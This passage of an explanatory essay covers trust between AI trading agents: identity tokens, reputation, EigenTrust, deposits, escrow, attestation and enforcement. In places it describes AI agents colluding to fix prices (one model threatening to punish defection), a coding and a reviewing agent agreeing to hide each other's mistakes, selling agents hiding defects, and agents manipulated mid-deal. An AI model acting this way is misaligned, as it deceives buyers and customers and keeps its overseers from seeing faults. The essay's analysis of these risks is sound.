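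An agent whose goal is to maximize profit could arrive at this without its owner asking for it, and one message might be enough. If one shop's agent promised to cooperate with the other and threatened to punish defection, as GPT-5.2 did with people in the Lancaster experiment, it would be offering to fix prices. The example shows why selling agents would have a reason to collude, but not how often they do.

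Agents could also coordinate in ways that no principal wants. If a coding agent and a reviewing agent agreed not to report each other's mistakes, both would look reliable, and the customer would get faulty software.

Shared errors can harm outsiders in a similar way even if the agents never communicate. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, only about 0.3% would have been left out. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, and accurate models should agree about them. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, that applicant cannot avoid the error by applying to another firm.

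### Where agents should check one another

Checking everything takes a lot of work. If each of ten agents rechecked the work of every agent before it, they would make 45 checks, and many of these would miss the same errors. Too much checking can also do direct harm. In Chen's game, the most cautious model's agents often died while they waited. But an agent that accepts everything it receives will sometimes build on a false figure, and later agents may have little chance of noticing.

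The choice is easier for a particular handover than for a whole team. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shop's serial numbers are not unique, and that correcting the mistake would cost $5 in the plan but $500 in the finished program. Asking the shop before anyone writes code saves an expected 0.02 × $495, or $9.90, so it is worth doing if asking costs $2. Asking after the code is finished would be worth much less, because most of the $500 would already be unavoidable. The answer should come from the shop or from inspecting the frames, because another agent that has read the same plan may only repeat the assumption.

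Agents can also trust each other's work without trusting each other with secrets. Ana's agent can use a helper's list of prices without telling the helper that she would pay $450. If the list is accurate, she gets its full benefit, and the helper can't leak the amount she would pay because it doesn't know it.

No such arrangement solves the problem with the two shops' agents, because their trust in each other helps the shops and harms the buyers. The owners therefore have good reason to want more of it. Anyone who judges these agents only by how well they serve the owners will count the $800 a week as a success.

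## Identity, reputation, guarantees and verification

Suppose Ana's purchasing agent finds a bicycle offered by an unfamiliar seller agent. It has no past deals with the seller to put into the Beta rule, and no contacts who can recommend the seller. It could still ask who owns the seller agent, look up other buyers' ratings, demand a deposit, or ask for proof of how the agent set its price. Each of these gives Ana grounds for trusting something different, and a seller can fully satisfy one of them and still sell her a bicycle with a cracked frame.

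### Who answers for an agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a buyer it cheats has to find a person or company to hold responsible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which doesn't show other drivers the owner's name but is linked to it in a registry. An intermediary could likewise hold the name of the person linked to an agent and disclose it only if something went wrong.

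South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build such a link from the login systems that websites already use. Ana logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is, and registers her agent there. The agent then carries three signed records, called tokens:

- The ID token describes Ana, just as in an ordinary login.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and may list its capabilities and limitations.
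- The delegation token, which Ana signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for her and until when.

A shop that receives the tokens can confirm that the buyer is an AI agent acting for Ana and that she has authorised the purchase. It can also learn what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video it cannot process, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat under the agent's diagnosis. If the agent's token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

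A delegation token limits resources better than it limits tasks. Ana can authorise an agent to spend up to $400, only with bicycle sellers and only until Sunday, and ordinary software can enforce each limit. She cannot write an equally precise rule against buying a bicycle that doesn't suit her. South and colleagues regard plain language alone as too ambiguous to enforce, and suggest that a language model translate plain instructions into formal rules for the user to approve.

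The seller's tokens can show Ana's agent that the bicycle's owner exists and has authorised a sale, but an owner with valid credentials may still have told the selling agent to hide a crack. The tokens also give Ana someone to pursue if she is deceived, and an owner who knows this has more reason to be honest.

Thieves can also steal credentials. Many agents identify themselves with a key, a secret string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey by the software company Gravitee, in which 46% of technical leaders said they still used shared keys for agents, and tests by the security firm DataDome, in which fake agent identities got through on roughly 80% of sites. Both companies sell products in this area, so their figures may overstate the problem. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds that even when the rightful owner holds the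 key, it does not show which program is using it, so the owner could replace an honest agent with a dishonest one and keep the key.

Access is also harder to control when one agent delegates to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0, the most common system for granting one service access to another, assumes that a person consents at the time and that access passes only one step. Either assumption may fail when an agent recruits a helper. Developers then often let the agent reuse the person's own token, so the two can't be told apart, or give it a key that grants far too much access. A proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires that no agent pass on more authority than it has. If Ana's agent may spend $400, it could authorise a helper to spend $30 on an inspection, but not $500.

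### The state of the standards

The standards were still unfinished in late 2026. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol agents use to describe themselves and exchange tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the release and concludes that existing protocols still leave a gap in legally attributing an agent's acts to someone. EMVCo, which sets technical specifications for payment cards, published a framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by 30 September (Biometric Update, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*). Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their separate protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

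The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. It asked for views on agent identity in February and received around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. It is still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell an agent from a person and how to confirm that someone delegated a task to it.

Companies have meanwhile set their own rules for agents. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised agents, after finding unintended purchases and misuse of its loyalty scheme. This rule blocks agents that follow their users' instructions as well as hijacked ones. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible, so they may have to pay for mistakes they could not have prevented.

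### When honesty pays

A reputation can inform buyers about a seller and give the seller a reason to behave. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) covers only the first use. It assumes that each agent has a fixed character that rewards and penalties do not change, so the record serves to tell good agents from bad. If reputation works as an incentive, even a seller that would otherwise cheat may be safe to deal with.

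Suppose a seller earns *R* in every round in which it is honest. If it cheats, it earns *T* once and loses all later business. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar expected in the next round, allowing for both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Staying honest is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*).

Honesty pays when this is at least *T*, which means

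*δ* ≥ 1 − *R*/*T*.

If an honest sale earns $5 and hiding a crack earns $15, *δ* must be at least two thirds for honesty to earn as much as cheating. The stream of honest sales is worth $15 if *δ* is two thirds and $50 if it is 0.9, but only $10 if it is 0.5, so a seller who is unsure of future sales has reason to cheat.

This assumes that buyers always discover cheating. If they discover only half of the hidden cracks, a seller that cheats has an even chance of keeping its business, and *δ* must be at least 0.8.

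### Whose future is at stake

This condition applies to a seller agent's owner, though it is easy to apply it to the agent by mistake. When the agent loses its customers, the owner loses income, but the agent itself may lose nothing. The owner can also delete this copy and start another on the same model. If both copies trade under the owner's name, the record survives the replacement and still gives the owner a reason to be honest. If the owner plans to close the business next week, *δ* is close to zero, however long the agent could keep running.

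An agent can also be less patient than its owner. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, points out that a pricing agent trained only on current profit ignores the future sales that a high price may lose. In an experiment by Anderson and Simester that Xie cites, customers who saw deep discounts on items for which they had recently paid more placed 14.8% fewer orders over the following 28 months. An agent that ignores such losses behaves as though *δ* were zero, so the buyer needs to know what the agent was trained to do as well as what its owner stands to lose.

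A pattern of cheating could also damage the business of the company that developed the underlying model, though selling one cracked bicycle matters little to a company with millions of users. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tying every agent in a market, including agents created by other agents, to its owner's verified legal identity. A record of cheating would then attach to the owner, who gets most of the gain, but not to a developer whose model caused the problem.

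### Fresh starts under new names

A seller that can change its name can cheat and still make future sales. Suppose it can open a new account for *k* dollars and sell from it immediately on the same terms. By cheating in every round and paying for a new account each time, it earns 15 − *k* per round instead of 5. Honesty pays only if *k* is at least $10. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a seller with a long future is no safer than one with a short future.

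A market can make new names less valuable by treating newcomers badly. With *δ* at 0.9, a seller that cheats and then earns nothing for three rounds before recovering its full business gets $15 now and about $33 from later sales. The total of about $48 is slightly less than the $50 from staying honest. Two rounds without income would not be enough to deter cheating. Honest newcomers have to wait three rounds too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that cooperation can survive even when names are easy to replace, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a reputation. An entry fee is an alternative, but it keeps out honest sellers who cannot afford it.

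Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply the idea to AI agents that trade on blockchains, shared public ledgers on which anyone can create an identity at little cost. They treat reputation as a kind of capital with two parts, the rating and the length of the record behind it. If two sellers have perfect ratings, one from three sales and the other from three hundred, the second will attract more business, so it loses more if it has to start again. But it also handles more money that it could steal. A seller with $50 of future profit at stake may be honest in every ordinary bicycle sale and still steal a $60 payment.

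Public records do not solve this, because a blockchain can show everything an identity has done without showing who controlled it or what name that person is using now.

### Fake raters and EigenTrust

One person can run many identities at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For example, someone posing as forty buyers can give a seller forty excellent ratings. AI agents make this easier because they can write a different review for each buyer and even complete the purchases.

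EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, counts a rating for more when the rater is itself trusted. Each participant divides a total weight of 1 among those with whom it has had good experiences. The system then calculates everyone's trust by repeating

*tⱼ* = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *cᵢⱼ* *tᵢ* + *a* *pⱼ*

until the values stop changing. Here *tⱼ* is the trust in participant *j*, and *cᵢⱼ* is the share of its weight that participant *i* gives to *j*. The values *pⱼ* add up to 1 and are positive only for a few participants that the system trusts from the start, and *a* is the share of trust that always returns to those participants.

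Suppose a marketplace is the only participant trusted from the start and *a* is 0.2. The marketplace divides its weight equally between two honest traders, A and B, who each give all their weight to the other. X and Y are fake identities that praise only each other.

| | Marketplace | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else rates the fakes | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| A gives X a quarter of its weight | 20% | 28% | 25% | 15% | 12% |

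In the first case, X and Y could create a thousand more admirers and still have no trust, because no one outside their group trusts them. In the second, X has won over one honest trader, perhaps with a few good sales. The fakes pass that trust among themselves and end up with more than a quarter of the total. EigenTrust makes fake ratings worthless on their own but rewards anyone who can deceive a trusted rater. It also treats bad experiences as zero, so a known cheat looks the same as a stranger.

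Honest ratings can also mislead when the agents run on language models. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, note that someone can manipulate an agent with an excellent reputation during a deal and make it act contrary to its record. The owner's incentives do little to prevent this, because the owner did not choose the behavior.

### Deposits and escrow

A deposit gives a seller something to lose even if it has no reputation. Take the seller that earns $5 from an honest sale and $15 from hiding a crack, and suppose it expects no further business. It posts a deposit *D* and loses it with probability *q* if it cheats. Cheating is unprofitable when

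15 − *qD* ≤ 5, or equivalently *D* ≥ 10/*q*.

If the market always detects cheating, a $10 deposit removes the gain from cheating. If it detects half of all cases, the deposit must be $20. An arbiter may take deposits from honest sellers by mistake. If that happens in one in ten honest sales, the deposit must be 10/(0.5 − 0.1), or $25, and an honest seller loses an average of $2.50 per sale, half its profit. Better detection is therefore usually worth more to honest sellers than larger deposits.

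Future business reduces the deposit a seller needs. A seller with a *δ* of 0.5 has a stream of honest sales worth $10, so with perfect detection a $5 deposit is enough to make up the difference. A seller with a *δ* of 0.9 needs no deposit.

A deposit that deters the seller may not compensate the buyer. A cracked frame costs the bicycle shop $40, but the seller would lose only a $10 deposit. Even a larger deposit won't deter someone who wants to cause harm and is willing to lose the money. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour rich participants and that a penalty cannot undo a catastrophe. Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money makes honest trading more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

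In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done what was agreed. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain in which a client funds a task, a provider submits the work and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. Ana's $400 could stay in escrow until a mechanic had examined the bicycle. The seller then couldn't take the money and disappear, but Ana might invent a crack to get out of the deal. Both would depend on the mechanic, and neither would be protected against a fault that appeared after the payment.

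### Insurance and liability

Insurance reduces the loss but doesn't make the seller more honest. If the shop has a 5% chance of losing $40, a premium that covers the average loss would be $2, the same price as its inspection. An insurer has to charge more than this to stay in business, but it also has a reason to find out which sellers' agents cause claims and charge those sellers more. A seller that pays the same premium whatever its record has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

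Legal liability works like a deposit, except that the money is collected only after the harm. If a seller owes $40 in damages for cheating but only one buyer in ten pursues the claim, cheating costs the seller $4 on average, which is too little to deter it from cheating for a $10 gain. Liability is no deterrent if the agent's owner has no money, lives outside the court's reach or cannot be found. Identity credentials are most useful in the last case.

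The law in this area is unsettled. According to Biometric Update, the lawyer Judie Rinearson told a panel that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by AI agents. The existing law on delegation was written with human representatives such as estate agents in mind. *AgentCity* (2026) argues that identity, reputation and legal enforcement are all inadequate for agents that may be pseudonymous, short-lived or active across borders. That seems right for agents with no identifiable owner, though a shop can refuse to deal with them. All three methods still apply to an agent with a known owner in the same country.

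### What a proof has to cover

An attestation is a statement, usually cryptographically signed, that something is true of an agent or its actions. For example, a sealed area of a computer chip can sign a statement of which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation met a condition without revealing the figures, so Ana's agent could prove that it can pay $400 without disclosing her $450 limit.

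Xie's model shows why even a perfect proof may not lead to a sale. A seller's agent estimates that an item is worth *m*ˢ, and its owner has promised to leave the buyer a share *η* of that value. The buyer's agent estimates the value as *m*ᴮ and must secure at least a share *σ* of it. They can trade only if

(1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ.

Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent thinks the bicycle is worth $500 to Ana and asks $400. Ana's agent thinks it is worth $450 and may pay at most $360. The two agents follow the same rule and still cannot agree. Proof that the seller's agent applied its rule correctly would not help, because nobody disputes that. Evidence for the $500 estimate, such as verified sales of similar bicycles, could help. If it persuaded Ana's agent, her limit would rise to the $400 asking price.

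In another case, both agents might agree that the value is $500, but Ana's agent might refuse the $400 price because it suspects that the seller's agent ignored its rule. Proof that the rule was followed could then save the sale, but more evidence of value would not help, because the value is not in dispute. If the seller had promised to leave only 10%, the price would be $450, above Ana's limit of $400, and no proof could close the gap.

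Xie also finds that attestation can make both sides more flexible. In a numerical example, an item is worth either 1 or 3. Without attestation, the seller's owner lets the agent charge whatever earns the most, and the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the value. With attestation, the seller commits to a restrained price and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, so it would pay up to 0.24 for the attestation. The result depends on the assumption that attestation raises the share of the seller's restraint that counts towards future business from 20% to 100%. Xie chose that increase for illustration and has no data on real agents, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

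A proof that a seller followed a rule also doesn't show that the price is fair. A seller could commit to charging each buyer 95% of what the buyer would pay, and prove that it had done so. People can also agree on the effects of personalised prices and still disagree about whether they are fair. Xie cites a study by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Consumers as a group lost 23% of their surplus, although more than 60% of them paid less.

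Sellers may also provide too little proof, because they pay for an attestation but receive none of what buyers save on inspections. They may provide too much when the proof mainly helps to justify a higher price.

### Who checks the attester

A signed statement about an agent is only as reliable as whoever made it. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. According to a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that they cite, the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. This can happen when the least trustworthy sites have the strongest reason to buy certification.

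*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) addresses the objection that attestation only moves the problem of trust to the attester. It proposes that attesters act as notaries rather than judges, publishing which test they ran, with what settings and what result, so that anybody could repeat it. Buyers would also set their own challenges. The paper concedes that an agent's maker and an attester can still profit from collusion before buyers notice, and that an attester can choose tests that flatter the agent. If a test is too expensive to repeat, the buyer still has to trust the attester. Hiring several attesters helps less if their errors are correlated.

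### The arrangements side by side

Hu and Rong compare six bases for trust between agents. They use "brief" for a credential that someone, usually a third party, has signed, and "constraint" for a technical limit on what an agent can do, such as a prepaid card's spending cap.

| Basis for trust | What it can show | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the agent says it can do | Whether this is true | The agent lies or overrates itself |
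| Brief | That an issuer vouches for an identity or skill | How the agent behaves now | The issuer is careless, corrupt or slow to withdraw it |
| Reputation | How raters say past deals went | What the agent will do when more is at stake | Fake ratings, new names, a betrayal saved for a large deal |
| Stake | That detected cheating costs money | Whether anyone will detect it | The gain exceeds the deposit, or the arbiter is biased |
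| Proof | That a program ran or met a condition | Whether the program did the right thing | The proof covers the wrong step, or the hardware is flawed |
| Constraint | The most harm the agent can do | What it does within its limits | The agent escapes, or the limits are too wide |

Existing protocols combine these differently. A2A relies mostly on the claims agents publish in an "AgentCard" and on the limits each company sets. That suits firms that already know each other. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, attaches a signed record of the user's authorisation to each payment and keeps card details away from the agent. The record shows that Ana authorised a purchase, but not that her agent chose sensibly. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents with no prior relationship, offers public registers of identities, ratings and independent checks. It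 matches the strength of the checks to what is at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would let agents read public information based on claims alone and require small refundable deposits for minor payments. Serious actions would require proof and a stake set according to the worst possible loss. They argue that a good reputation could never replace either, because language models remain open to manipulation whatever their record. The argument is plausible, but they compare the designs only in theory and do not measure how often each one fails.

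Their preference for proof also suits digital work better than bicycles. A program can prove that it added up a column correctly, but no cryptographic proof can establish that a bicycle frame has no crack. A mechanic has to inspect the frame, and the resulting report is a brief rather than a proof, however securely it is signed.

### Does enforcement make trust unnecessary?

Some designers want to do without trust altogether. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a protocol that lets agents that mistrust one another recompute the evidence themselves, without a trusted central provider. The best argument for this view is that a buyer who can check the result doesn't need to judge the seller's character. With a perfect inspection, the bicycle shop can profitably deal with a seller even if only slightly more than 20% of the seller's frames are sound. Character is also especially hard to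 judge when a model update can change it overnight. This argument seems correct for claims that anyone can check easily and completely.

Automated checks cannot verify many important claims. A buyer who uses them still relies on the people who wrote the checking software, built the chips and decided what to check. One agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list without breaking any limit that the software enforced. Trusting an agent largely means expecting it to behave acceptably where no limit applies.

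Others think enforcement supports trust. Chan and colleagues point out that HTTPS, which encrypts payments on websites, helped make possible an online retail market worth trillions of dollars. By removing one danger, encryption makes it easier for customers to trust the shop with the rest, including sending the goods. Deposits and escrow can likewise help a new seller get the first deal it may need to start building a record. If Xie is right, proof also leads owners to give their agents more freedom. This view fits Ana's purchase best, because she can enforce a spending limit but has to trust her agent's judgement about which bicycle to buy.

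The remaining view is that enforcement crowds out trust. The best-known evidence is from a study of people, in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Israel introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. A seller might similarly come to regard a $10 deposit as the price of hiding a crack. An AI agent may have no sense of obligation, but a deposit could still weaken its owner's.

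Enforcement can also keep a record from showing whether an agent is honest, and this argument doesn't depend on human psychology. Suppose a seller has completed 19 clean deals under a deposit so large that cheating would have been foolish. The Beta rule gives it a reliability above 95%, but an honest seller and a dishonest one would have produced the same record. When the shop stops requiring the deposit, it knows whether the seller is competent but almost nothing about whether it is honest. A marketplace could avoid this by lowering the deposit in small steps, so that the record gradually includes deals in which the seller could have gained a little by cheating and did not.
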